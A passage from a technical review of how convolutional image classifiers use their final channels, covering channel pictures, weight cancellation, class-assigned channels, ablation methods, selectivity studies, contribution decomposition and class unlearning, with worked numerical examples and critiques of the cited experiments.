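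These 32 channels are also less than 2% of the 1,920 that reach global average pooling. Williamson and colleagues repeated the count at the last normalisation layer, which contains all 1,920, and the typical number rose to about 1,050. They describe this as nearly all the channels, but it is 55%, about the same share as in the last convolution. On these figures, DenseNet's classes are not unusually sparse.

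They argue separately for selectivity using *saliency maps*, which mark the image regions that support a class. For each image, they made maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. All six methods they tried gave a median overlap significantly below 50% at DenseNet's last convolution, but only two did at the last normalisation layer.

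The last convolution seems to distinguish the two classes better, but a map there shows only what its 32 channels add, while a map at the normalisation layer includes everything the head receives. The network's two leading classes are often similar animals or objects, and the same part of the picture may support both, in which case their maps should overlap heavily.

A count doesn't show whether two classes activate the same channels either. One measure that does is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a visual tool that shows this similarity between the activations of different images. In the paper's example, different kinds of shark have highly similar activations, as do different kinds of cat.

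### Active channels and used channels

A channel can be active for every cat image and still do nothing to favour "cat" over "dog". The difference between the two logits is

z_cat − z_dog = (b_cat − b_dog) + Σ_k (w_cat,k − w_dog,k) m_k.

A channel with a mean of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for both classes adds 3 to each logit and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A channel with a mean of 0.1 and weights of 4 and −4 changes that difference by 0.8. Ranking the channels by their means would put the first above the second, although only the second affects the difference.

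A channel's usefulness also depends on which classes are being compared. A channel that responds to fur may have the same weight for "cat" and "dog" but a much lower one for "car", so it helps rule out "car" but doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. In the three-class example with means (0, 1, 1), the first channel is inactive for cats but still informative, because the logit for "cat" would fall if it became active.

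A channel's activity shows only that the channel responds. To tell whether the classification head uses that response, we need to know the head's weights for the channel, how the channel's mean activation varies between images, and which class scores second.

### Rendering one channel as an image

Shu examined the final channels by turning each one into a picture. The method starts with the channel's map for a given image and sets all the other channels to zero. It then sends this map backwards through the network using the derivatives that training normally uses to adjust weights. If A_k is the map of channel k and X is the image, the result is the gradient of

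½ Σ_l A_k(l)²

with respect to the pixels of X. It shows which small changes to the pixels would most strongly increase the channel's squared activation.

These raw gradients look little like the input. One reason is that the network halves its grid several times, and the backward pass through each halving inserts zeros between the values, which can leave periodic artefacts. Shu therefore added a correction at each change of stage and near the input. It normalises each two-dimensional grid in the backward signal to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset.

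Shu trained only these scales and offsets to reconstruct the input from a sum of the channel pictures, each weighted by its channel's share of the total activation. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the reconstructions scored 41.7 on a structural similarity measure where identical images score 100. The raw gradients scored 4.8, and a separately trained decoder network scored 15.9.

The pictures of individual channels were much alike. Each showed the object, its surroundings and the general layout of the scene, even when the channel was only weakly active. They differed in colour, texture and emphasis. Shu calls this organisation "holographic", after holograms, in which each fragment contains the whole picture.

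To measure the resemblance, Shu calculated how much of the pictures' total energy (the sum of their squared pixel values) scaled copies of one common image account for. The average share was 77.4% for a ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and 95.9% for a ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs. In four control conditions, such as shuffling the pixels, the highest shares were 15.2% and 19.7%. After Shu subtracted the average channel picture from each one, the shares fell to 13.4% and 24.1%, close to the controls, which indicates that most of the resemblance is a single component common to all the channels.

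Other figures in the appendix do not fit these. If the pictures have equal strength, as the last correction should nearly guarantee, and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ, then a share of about ρ lies along the common image. Shu reports pairwise similarities of only 0.18 to 0.21 before removing the common component, which would give a share of about 20%. Shu does report 20.9% for a version of the calculation that combines the images before finding the common component. But the effect of subtracting the average picture implies that all the channels contain the same component with the same sign, and in that case combining the images shouldn't reduce the share so much. Shu does not say which network the lower figures come from, so they may be for a different set of pictures.

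### Cancellation between positive and negative weights

The channel pictures can also be combined with the head's weights for a class. If V_k is the picture of channel k, the class picture is

Σ_k w_ck V_k.

Shu split this sum into the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights, then measured how much of the energy in each part and in the full sum falls on the object. For ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200, the share was 42.5% for each part and 72.2% for their sum. Another analysis, using the predicted class instead of the correct one, gave about 82% for the sum. Objects cover roughly 40% to 55% of the image area in the datasets, so the separate parts are barely concentrated on the object, while their sum clearly is. The same pattern appeared in four convolutional networks and on both the bird and the pet photographs.

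Shu explains this by writing each channel picture as a multiple of a shared scene B plus a remainder δ_k:

V_k = C_k B + δ_k.

The class picture then becomes

B Σ_k w_ck C_k + Σ_k w_ck δ_k.

If the positive and negative terms in the first sum nearly cancel, the shared scene disappears and only the weighted remainders are left.

A two-pixel example shows how a weighted sum of channels can isolate an object that neither channel isolates alone. Suppose the first pixel is the object, the second is background, and two channels have the values (11, 10) and (9, 10). The object pixel has 55% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in the first channel and 45% in the second. Adding the channels with weights of 1 and −1 gives (2, 0), which has all its energy on the object.

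The algebra is exact for any set of pictures, because subtracting two similar images always leaves their differences. The empirical claim is that these differences lie mostly on the object. The foreground shares support this claim, but Shu doesn't report the size of Σ_k w_ck C_k, which would measure the cancellation directly.

Shu also left out an important control, which is to shuffle a class's weights among the channels and make the class picture again. The shuffled weights have the same sum, so they would also cancel a scene that all channels share equally. If the new picture were still concentrated on the object, the reason would be that the channel pictures differ most there, perhaps because the object has more texture than the background, rather than that the head has learned which differences identify the class.

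The class picture also doesn't show how much each channel contributes to the logit. Channel k adds its weight times its mean, w_ck m_k, so a channel with a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.01 adds only 0.02. But the correction gives all the pictures nearly the same contrast, and this channel's picture is multiplied by 2 in the sum, as if the channel were strongly active. The class activation maps of Zhou and colleagues don't have this problem, because they use the channels' actual values.

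The cancellation may also be specific to some networks. Shu repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with the pet photographs, and the full sum was not more concentrated on the object than both of its parts. Shu trained new heads on the bird and pet datasets for all the networks in the foreground analysis, so their weights are not those of the original ImageNet classifiers.

### How much of the scene comes from the method

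A final channel in ResNet-50 has 49 values and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, so the channel can't contain the fine detail in its picture. The learned corrections can't either, since they are a scale and an offset for each grid and are the same for every image.

The detail must come from the derivatives, which depend on the image at every layer. For example, the derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the image determines where the backward signal gets through. In the early layers, this pattern can closely follow the edges of the scene. Every channel's signal passes back through the same early layers, which could make all the pictures resemble the input even if the final channels had little in common.

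The table compares the trained corrections with Shu's controls, which are untrained corrections and corrections trained with a penalty for spreading energy widely. *Spread* is 1 when a channel picture's energy is uniform over the image. *Similarity* compares the combined reconstruction with the input and is 1 when they are identical.

| Corrections | Spread, birds | Similarity, birds | Spread, pets | Similarity, pets |
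|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.894 | 0.378 | 0.899 | 0.473 |
| Untrained | 0.869 | 0.014 | 0.858 | 0.068 |
| Trained, weak penalty | 0.739 | 0.472 | 0.826 | 0.452 |
| Trained, medium penalty | 0.595 | 0.422 | 0.532 | 0.317 |

In an untrained network, the energy is spread almost as widely, but the reconstruction looks nothing like the input, so wide spread alone doesn't show that a channel retains the scene. The spread can also change. On the bird photographs, the weak penalty made the channel pictures more concentrated and improved the reconstruction.

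The training objective may also make the channel pictures alike. At each step, Shu's program draws eight channels at random, favouring the more active ones, and compares a reconstruction from these with the whole input. Suppose it averages the eight pictures and uses the squared error. The expected error is then

‖X − V̄‖² + (1/8) · (average of ‖V_k − V̄‖²),

where V̄ is the average picture over all possible draws. The second term penalises every difference between one channel's picture and the average. Shu uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, but since that is also convex, differences between the pictures can again only raise the expected error. The corrections have few parameters and may not be able to remove the differences, but the training rewards them for trying.

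A direct test would keep the image's derivatives and trained corrections but replace the channel's map with random values or another image's map. If the original scene still appeared, it would have come from the derivatives. The controls for the common image don't include this test. Until someone runs it, the pictures are good evidence that the whole network's state retains the scene, but weak evidence that each final channel does.

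### Networks with one class per channel

The three-class example with means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is what an interpretable network might look like, because each channel belongs to one class. Network In Network had one map per class. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, extended this idea to a group of maps for each class. If class c has R maps, its score is

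Y_c = (1/R) Σ_k m_k,

where the sum runs over only the channels in its group. This is a linear head whose weights are fixed at 1/R for a class's own channels and 0 for all the others. The network, FA-CNN, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores instead of using softmax.

The head has no negative weights, so it can't cancel a shared background by subtracting one channel from another. Any background that activates a class's maps raises that class's score, and only the convolutional layers can suppress it. Averaging the R maps of a class directly gives its class activation map.

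Farvardin and Chapman also wanted a channel to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. They replaced the usual skip connection with

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_{L−1} + (1/L) tanh(F(X_{L−1}))),

where X_L is the output of layer L and F stands for the layer's convolutions. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a new layer can change a channel only slightly. After rescaling, no value changes by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next in their 24-layer network.

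The experiments used 20 channels per class for CIFAR-10 and six per class for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. All rows except the last show results from a basic training procedure without momentum or weight decay, two standard training aids.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN, channels assigned to classes | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
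| FA-CNN with an ordinary linear head | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
| Ordinary skip connections and linear head | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| Best ResNet with standard training | 94.89 | 78.10 | 83.44 |

FA-CNN is 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the best standard ResNet, but this difference combines the effect of the design with that of a better training procedure. When only the head is changed, assigning the channels to classes lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and raises it by 1.7 and 4.3 points on the other two datasets.

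The fixed assignment therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance much with up to 100 classes. The gain on ImageNet-100 is large, but it may depend on the basic training procedure, since fixed weights could help less once the ordinary head trains well. Farvardin and Chapman have no result for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Six channels per class would require 6,000 channels, but ResNet-50 has only 2,048, or about two per class.

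FA-CNN shows that a network can learn a separate group of channels for each class when its head allows no other arrangement. An ordinary ResNet's head allows either this arrangement or a distributed one, and training favours whichever gives a lower loss.

### Class structure in combinations of residual branches

A class might also show up in how the layers combine to produce the final channels. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, looked for this in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Each block has a *residual branch*, whose output the network adds to the skip connection. They switched these branches on and off in every possible combination, which meant 256 combinations for ResNet-18's eight branches and 65,536 for ResNet-34's 16.

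They used the results to separate the effect of each branch from the effects that arise only when several are on together. Suppose there are two branches and a class's logit is 1 with both off, 3 with only branch 1 on, 2 with only branch 2 on, and 7 with both on. Branch 1 adds 2 and branch 2 adds 1, which would give a logit of 4. The remaining 3 is their *interaction*. For a set S of branches, the general formula is

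Δ_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T),

where v(T) is the logit with only the branches in T switched on, and |S| is the number of branches in S. Adding Δ_S over all sets, including the empty one, gives back the full network's logit exactly.

Yan and colleagues listed the largest interactions for each image and compared the lists across images using Jaccard similarity. They measured an interaction's size by the change in all 1,000 logits together, which needs no class label. They also measured it by the change in only the logit of the class that the network predicts for that image.

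With all the logits, images of the same class had slightly more similar lists than images of different classes. For the three largest interactions in ResNet-18, the average similarity was 0.633 within a class and 0.597 between classes. This gap of 0.036 was the largest for that network, and the largest for ResNet-34 was 0.032. Randomly shuffling the class labels reduced the gaps to at most 0.002, so the difference is probably real. But it is small, because most images share the same main interactions whatever their class.

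With only the predicted class's logit, the gaps rose to 0.125 and 0.044. For each image, Yan and colleagues also checked whether the image with the most similar list of 32 interactions had the same class. It did for 24.2% of images in ResNet-18 and 9.9% in ResNet-34, compared with 0.39% and 0.33% when they used all the logits. Chance is about 0.1%.

The higher figures are hard to interpret because the measurement depends on the predicted class. Suppose the interactions affected the 1,000 logits in the same way for every image. Two images predicted as "cat" would have identical lists, since both would describe the "cat" logit, and an image predicted as "dog" would have a different list, describing the "dog" logit. The predicted class could be identified from the lists even though the interactions did not vary between images. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is conditioned on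 the decision and treat the results from all the logits as the more conservative evidence. Comparing every pair of images on the same logit would be a better test.

The largest interactions also leave out much of what determines the prediction. Yan and colleagues ranked the interactions by their effect on all the logits and added up only the largest half. The result agreed with ResNet-18's prediction for 87.7% of images, but with ResNet-34's for only 0.6%. In ResNet-34, many large terms cancel, and the smaller ones determine the class. Each branch in the last stage also writes to all the final channels, so even a strong class pattern among the branches would not show which channels carry it.

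## Removing channels and keeping only a few

Ablation directly tests whether a prediction depends on a channel by removing the channel's contribution and comparing the network's outputs before and after. For the final feature maps, the head's formula gives the change in every logit, so only the effect on accuracy requires an experiment.

### The effect of removing a final channel

Setting every value of channel k to zero makes its mean zero, which removes one term from the logit of class c:

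new z_c = z_c − w_ck m_k.

If the network originally predicts class a, removing channel k reduces class a's lead over class b by (w_ak − w_bk) m_k. The prediction changes only if this reduction exceeds the original lead over at least one class b.

In the earlier example with two channels, the logits are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The first channel contributes 1.5 to "cat" and −1 to "dog", so removing it changes the logits to −0.8 and 1.6, and the network predicts "dog". The second channel contributes −1 to "cat" and 1.6 to "dog", so removing it changes the logits to 1.7 and −1. The network still predicts "cat", but the margin grows from 0.1 to 2.7.

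Removing several final channels lowers each logit by the sum of their separate contributions. The effects on accuracy don't add up this way, because a prediction changes only when another class's logit overtakes that of the predicted class.

### Zero or the average

*Zero ablation* sets a channel to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many images. If μ_k is that average, mean ablation lowers the logit by w_ck (m_k − μ_k). The effect of zero ablation has two parts:

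w_ck m_k = w_ck (m_k − μ_k) + w_ck μ_k.

A channel's contribution to the score for class c has one part that varies between images and averages to zero, and another that is the same for every image and acts like a change to the constant b_c. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, so it tests whether the predictions depend on how the channel varies, while zero ablation removes both parts and tests whether the network can do without the channel's entire output.

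If the first channel in the example averages 1.2 over many images, mean ablation gives logits of 1.0 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The prediction is still "cat", whereas zero ablation changed it to "dog".

Whether a removed channel is set to zero or to its average matters most for a channel that is nearly constant across images, and little for a very selective one. For example, a channel with a mean of 3 for one of 1,000 equally common classes and 0 for the rest has an overall average of 0.003, so the two replacements are almost the same. Either replacement can produce feature maps outside the network's normal distribution.

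### Why earlier layers have no such formula

Suppose channels A and B both have the value 1 at some location in an earlier layer. The next layer could compute ReLU(A + B − 1), which equals 1 but would fall to 0 if either channel were set to 0. Over two layers, the network could also compute ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1), which reaches 1 if either channel does and then stops rising.

Both outputs are 1 when channels A and B are active. Removing A lowers the first output to 0 but leaves the second at 1. Removing both channels lowers both outputs to 0. So the effect of removing A depends on B and on what the later layers compute, and no fixed weight can predict it.

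### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A set of channels is *necessary* for a class if the network no longer recognises the class without it. It is *sufficient* if the network still recognises the class with only that set. Both properties depend on the value that replaces the removed channels, and both assume the rest of the network is unchanged.

Redundancy can hide a channel's role even at the last layer, where the logits are simple sums. Suppose two channels each add 2 to the lead of "cat" over "dog", and the bias terms subtract 1, so "cat" leads by 3. Removing either channel alone reduces the lead to 1, and the prediction is unchanged. Removing both reduces it to −1, and the prediction becomes "dog". Either channel is sufficient to keep the prediction, but at least one is necessary. An experiment that removed one channel at a time would find that neither affects the prediction.

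If the constants subtract 3 instead, the same two contributions give a lead of 1. Removing either channel then changes the prediction, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

The final channels are considerably redundant in practice, at least for what a classifier can decode. Shu trained a new linear classifier on a subset of the final channels of a frozen ConvNeXt-Base. Removing 90% of the channels lowered accuracy from 88.23% to 87.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.39% to 93.46% on the pet photographs.

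Shu chose the channels one at a time, each time taking the one with the most variance that the channels already chosen could not predict. For two channels with correlation ρ, this favours a large value of

(variance of the first) × (variance of the second) × (1 − ρ²),

which is zero if one channel just repeats the other. With only 2% of the channels left, about 21 of 1,024, this method gave 82.20% on CIFAR-100. Random channels gave 80.72% on average, and the most active channels gave 80.17%. High activity was thus a slightly worse guide than chance, presumably because many of the most active channels carry the same information. Because Shu trained a new classifier each time, the results don't show that the original head would work with so few channels.

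Removing many channels at once, in different combinations, can reveal redundant channels because a channel's substitutes are sometimes removed with it. In *CHIP*, Cui, Wang and Wang (2019) switched off about 100 random subsets of a layer's channels in VGG-16 for each of 1.3 million images. They then fitted the resulting class predictions with a weighted sum of the remaining channels' means.

They also penalised the absolute values of the weights, as Wong and colleagues did for their sparse heads, so the fitted weights may not show the redundancy that the random subsets revealed. Cui and colleagues tested the weights by using them to locate objects. The error was 51.45%, compared with 56.47% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation maps. This test evaluates the maps but doesn't establish which channels the network needs.

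### The dispute over selective channels

If a channel responds almost only to zebras, one might expect the network to need it more than a channel with no obvious preference. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience. For each unit (a channel, in a convolutional layer), they calculated the average activity for every class. The index is

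(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over the other classes. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments that removed units from trained image classifiers and compared the loss of overall accuracy with each unit's selectivity index. Most units had little effect when removed, and selectivity was a poor guide to which ones mattered. Networks that had memorised their training images also lost more accuracy when units were removed than networks that generalised well.

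Morcos and colleagues point out that the index doesn't measure how much information a unit gives about the class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit has the value 4 for five of them and 0 for the others. Its index is only 0.38, but it narrows the class down to five, which is one bit of information. A unit that responds to a single class has an index of 1 but gives only 0.47 bits. To check that their result did not depend on the index, Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about any number of classes, and got similar results.

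*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou and colleagues, measured the accuracy of each class separately. For each unit, they recorded the largest drop in any class's accuracy when that unit was removed. A maximum over many classes can be large by chance, so they compared these drops with the effect of removing random directions.

A random direction is a mixture of all the units in a layer. For two units with the values 3 and 1, one such mixture is their average, 2, and removing it leaves 1 and −1. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. Most units therefore matter mainly to some classes, and matter more to those classes than a random direction does.

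This result is stronger in a scene classifier. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Bau and colleagues (2020) removed a small set of units, the network could no longer recognise particular classes.

These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because a selective channel can be essential to its class but no more important than an unselective one to overall accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If removing channel A causes 40 new errors, all on zebras, accuracy on zebras falls by 80 percentage points. If removing channel B causes 40 new errors, each in a different class, no class loses more than 2 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points in both cases (40 of 50,000 images).

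Redundancy also makes the original result hard to interpret. If ten channels respond to zebras, removing one may have no effect, but removing all ten may leave the network unable to recognize zebras. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), both by Leavitt and Morcos, discuss this experiment.

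Leavitt and Morcos raise another limitation of all ablations of a trained network. The other units adapted to the removed unit during training, so removing it may hurt performance even if a network trained without it would have done equally well. They therefore added a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become, and concluded that selectivity can be harmful. In later work, they found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial changes, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural corruptions.

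Selectivity may also matter only at some stages of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first few epochs. Experiments that remove units from a fully trained network could not have shown this.

A weight's size is not a dependable guide to its importance either. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual weights rather than whole channels and measured the loss of accuracy. The largest 10% of weights and the most important 10% overlapped by at most about 25%. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so size does give some information about importance.

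They also removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below the original, and most of the loss that retraining didn't recover came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%. Retraining gives a stricter test of whether the removed weights are necessary, because it lets the rest of the network compensate.

### Contributions instead of activations

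To predict which channels matter, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure a channel's *contribution* to the output as well as its activation. They call their method CODEC. The simplest form of contribution is a value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it,

h · ∂y/∂h,

where h is a value in a feature map and y is a logit. In the final feature maps, the derivative at every location is w_ck divided by the number of locations, so a channel's total contribution is w_ck m_k. This is exactly what the logit loses under zero ablation.

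The derivative is less informative in earlier layers, because it describes only a tiny change. In the example where either A or B is enough, slightly lowering A leaves the output at 1. The derivative is zero for both channels, and so are their contributions, even though together they produce the entire output.

Melander and colleagues therefore mostly use *integrated gradients*. This method moves from a baseline input to the actual image, here in ten steps, and adds up how much each channel contributes to the change in the output at each step. The channels' contributions sum to the total change.

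In both examples, let A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises only in the second half of the path if the network needs both channels, and only in the first half if either is enough. The method gives A and B a contribution of 0.5 each in both cases, but removing A alone lowers the output by 1 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second. Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, which is right for the last layer but too strong for earlier ones, where distinguishing these cases requires an ablation.

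In blocks throughout ResNet-50, across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, contributions to the predicted class's logit were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and increasingly so in later blocks. A highly active channel can also lower that logit, which its activation alone would not reveal.

In early blocks, channels with strong positive contributions at some locations tended to have strong negative ones at others. This correlation weakened towards the end of the network. Part of the trend follows from algebra. The final values are never negative and the head uses one weight for the whole channel, so with the simple form of contribution, a final channel can't both raise and lower the same logit within one image.

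### How CODEC finds groups of channels

The next step looks for groups of channels that contribute together. Melander and colleagues keep only the positive contributions and train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few components. Each component, or *mode*, is a list of non-negative channel weights. Each image has a *loading* for every mode, and the method sets loadings below a threshold to zero. If D is the table of modes and z the list of loadings, training minimises

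‖c − Dz‖²,

where c is the list of channel contributions for an image.

With three channels, the modes could be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). An image that uses only the first mode, with a loading of 1, has the contributions (2, 1, 0), and an image that uses both, each with a loading of 1, has (2, 2, 3). In ResNet-50, there were three times as many modes as channels, and they accounted for about 85% of the variance in the contributions. A version trained on activations did about equally well.

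They found the mode for each class by correlating the loadings with the class labels. Modes of contributions matched the classes better than modes of activations, particularly in intermediate blocks. Some of this advantage is expected because, although the autoencoder was given no labels, the contributions are defined relative to the predicted class's logit. Yan and colleagues' measurements have the same problem, so the ablations are a fairer comparison.

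### Removing or keeping the channels for one class

Melander and colleagues ranked the channels by their weights in the mode that best matched a class, then either removed the highest-ranked ones or kept only those. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they divided the accuracy after this change by the accuracy before it, for both that class and a randomly chosen other class.

Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. ResNet-50's blocks output between 256 and 2,048 channels, so 2% is about 5 to 41 channels. Across the classes, modes of contributions identified these class-specific channels more reliably than modes of activations did, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the target class.

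This is good evidence that small groups of channels are necessary for particular classes in the network as trained. It agrees with the class-by-class results of Zhou and colleagues and extends them to groups. Removing a whole group shows its effect more clearly because redundant channels within the group can't compensate for one another.

The tests of sufficiency are weaker. With only the selected channels left, the network was still accurate on black widows but not on other classes, which doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Suppose only one channel remains, its weight is 2 for "black widow" and at most 0.5 for every other class, and all classes have equal bias terms. Any image that activates this channel even slightly is then labeled "black widow". If every image does, the network is right about every black widow and wrong about everything else. Melander and colleagues report accuracy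 on the target and other classes, but not how often other images receive the target's label, which would show whether the network distinguishes them.

They also tested dogs as a group. They added up all the modes whose correlation with the dog breeds exceeded 0.2 and removed the highest-ranked channels from blocks 12 to 15. The network could no longer classify dogs, while other classes were largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels had the opposite effect, but the same doubt about false positives applies.

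Ablation became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues interpret as a possible shift in how the network represents meaning. Their supplement counts blocks from 0, so block 7 is the first block of ResNet-50's third stage, where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024 and the grid shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14. This change in architecture could explain some of the jump.

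A channel's contribution to a single logit also does not include its effect on the competing classes. Melander and colleagues calculated contributions to the difference between the two highest logits, and these were similarly sparse. Repeating the ablations using these contributions would show whether they identify the necessary channels better.

The gap between activation and use was larger in a vision transformer. In the later half of the network, removing the parts that activation modes linked to a class harmed other classes more than that class. Removing an attention layer or an MLP layer lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection carries earlier information past the missing layer. A small effect can therefore mean that the information had another route, rather than that the removed part was unused.

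### Channels linked to a cat's tail

Shu scored each channel by the share of its picture's energy that fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then used the same ranking for every Birman test image. With 70% of channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the highest-scoring channels were removed first, 0.88 when the lowest-scoring channels were removed first, and 0.83 when the order was random.

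The ranking worked on photographs other than the one it came from, so it predicts something about the class. But the channels with high tail scores may contribute more to the "Birman" logit regardless of which part of the cat they respond to. For final channels, w_ck m_k gives these contributions exactly, so a better test would compare channels with equal contributions but different tail scores. Rankings based on the face or the background would also help, because if they gave the same curves, the tail would have no special role.

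Another sign of redundancy is that the network still gave "Birman" a probability of 0.61 after losing the 70% of its channels that Shu expected to matter most.

### Making a network forget a class

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a network without retraining it. Muizz and colleagues developed a method, UnAct, that selects channels by activation alone, so it provides a practical test of whether active channels are the ones needed to recognize a class.

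The experiments used a ResNet-18 with 512 final channels, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes. To make the network forget a class, the method averages each final channel over images of that class and selects the channels with the highest averages. It then multiplies the weights into and out of these channels by a factor below 1, and repeats the procedure if necessary. On CIFAR-10, it weakened six channels in each of 20 rounds, so at most 120 different channels. On CIFAR-100, it weakened 52 channels in a single round.

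The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five forgotten classes per dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten class, before | 93.28 | 88.96 | 81.00 |
| Forgotten class, after | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forgotten class, only head weights changed | 0.6 | 20.2 | 41.4 |
| Other classes, after | 95.59 | 84.90 | 76.56 |
| Other classes, network retrained without the class | 95.60 | 85.69 | 77.71 |

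The third row is the closest to the ablation formula, because changing only the head leaves the channel means unchanged. On CIFAR-100, multiplying a channel's head weights by 0.3 lowers each logit by 0.7 w_ck m_k. This halved accuracy on the forgotten class. The full method also weakens the last convolution, but part of the signal still reaches these channels through the skip connection.

The method never compares the class with the others, so it could have selected channels that respond to everything. To check, Muizz and colleagues measured selectivity as

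(a_f − a_r) / (a_f + a_r),

where a_f is a channel's average for the forgotten class and a_r its average for the remaining classes. They applied this to the quarter of the channels that were most active for each forgotten class, which is 128 of the 512.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selectivity | 0.574 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Share of the forgotten class's activation (%) | 83.7 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
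| Share of the other classes' activation (%) | 19.1 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Ratio of the two shares | 4.38 | 3.19 | 2.54 |

Muizz and colleagues conclude that channels become less specific to a class as more classes share them. On CIFAR-100, the 128 channels important to the forgotten class carry 25.2% of the other classes' activation. That is almost exactly their share of all channels, so for the other classes they are about as active as the average channel.

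Part of the fall in the ratio comes from always selecting 128 channels. Suppose each channel belonged to only one class, and all channels were equally active for their own class. With 10 classes, about 51 of the 128 would belong to the forgotten class, and the remaining 77 would carry 16.7% of the other classes' activation, for a ratio of 6.0. With 20 and 100 classes, the ratio would fall to about 4.8 and 4.1, even though classes shared no channels. But the selected channels would carry 100% of the forgotten class's activation on every dataset. The measured share falls from 83.7% to 64.0%, so the classes also spread over more channels, many of which other classes use.

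Because classes share channels, removing several classes in a row can lower accuracy on those that remain. Between the first and fifth class removals, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 85.1% to 70.1% on CIFAR-20. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 95.2% to 96.6%, as one would expect with fewer classes to choose from.

A network can have zero accuracy on a class while its features still contain information about that class. Muizz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the pooled vectors of the edited networks to distinguish the forgotten class from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored at least 0.98. Networks retrained without the class scored almost as high, about 0.96 or more, because features learned from other classes also separate it. Preventing the head from choosing the class, which changes no features,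 also matched the accuracy of retraining to within 0.33 percentage points.

Brief retraining shows more clearly what the edited networks retained. Muizz and colleagues gave the networks ten training steps, each with five images of the forgotten class mixed with images of the other classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class returned to 83.6% in the edited networks, compared with 1.2% in networks that had never seen it.

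## Swapping the zero-frequency term between two images

Shuffling and ablation destroy information in the feature maps, whereas a transplant replaces it with information from another image. The predicted class then indicates which of the two images the output depends on at that point. In a June 2026 preprint, Yıldırım transplants Fourier coefficients of ResNet-50's feature maps, one block at a time, to find the depth at which class information reaches the channel means.

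### The experiment of 1981

A Fourier coefficient is a complex number, F = |F| · exp(iφ), where the magnitude |F| is the strength of a wave and φ is its phase. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) combined the phases of each of two photographs with the magnitudes of the other and transformed the results back into images. Each image looked more like the photograph that had supplied its phases. Combining a photograph's phases with magnitudes averaged over many unrelated photographs also gave a recognisable image, but keeping its magnitudes and setting all phases to zero did not.

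Their explanation is that phase records where things are. The row (4, 0, 0, 0) has the Fourier coefficients 4, 4, 4 and 4. Moving the 4 one place to the right gives (0, 4, 0, 0), with the coefficients 4, −4i, −4 and 4i. This changes only the phases, and every magnitude is still 4. People recognise a picture largely by the position of its lines and edges, so wrong phases do more damage than wrong magnitudes. The evidence for photographs was a few examples judged by eye.

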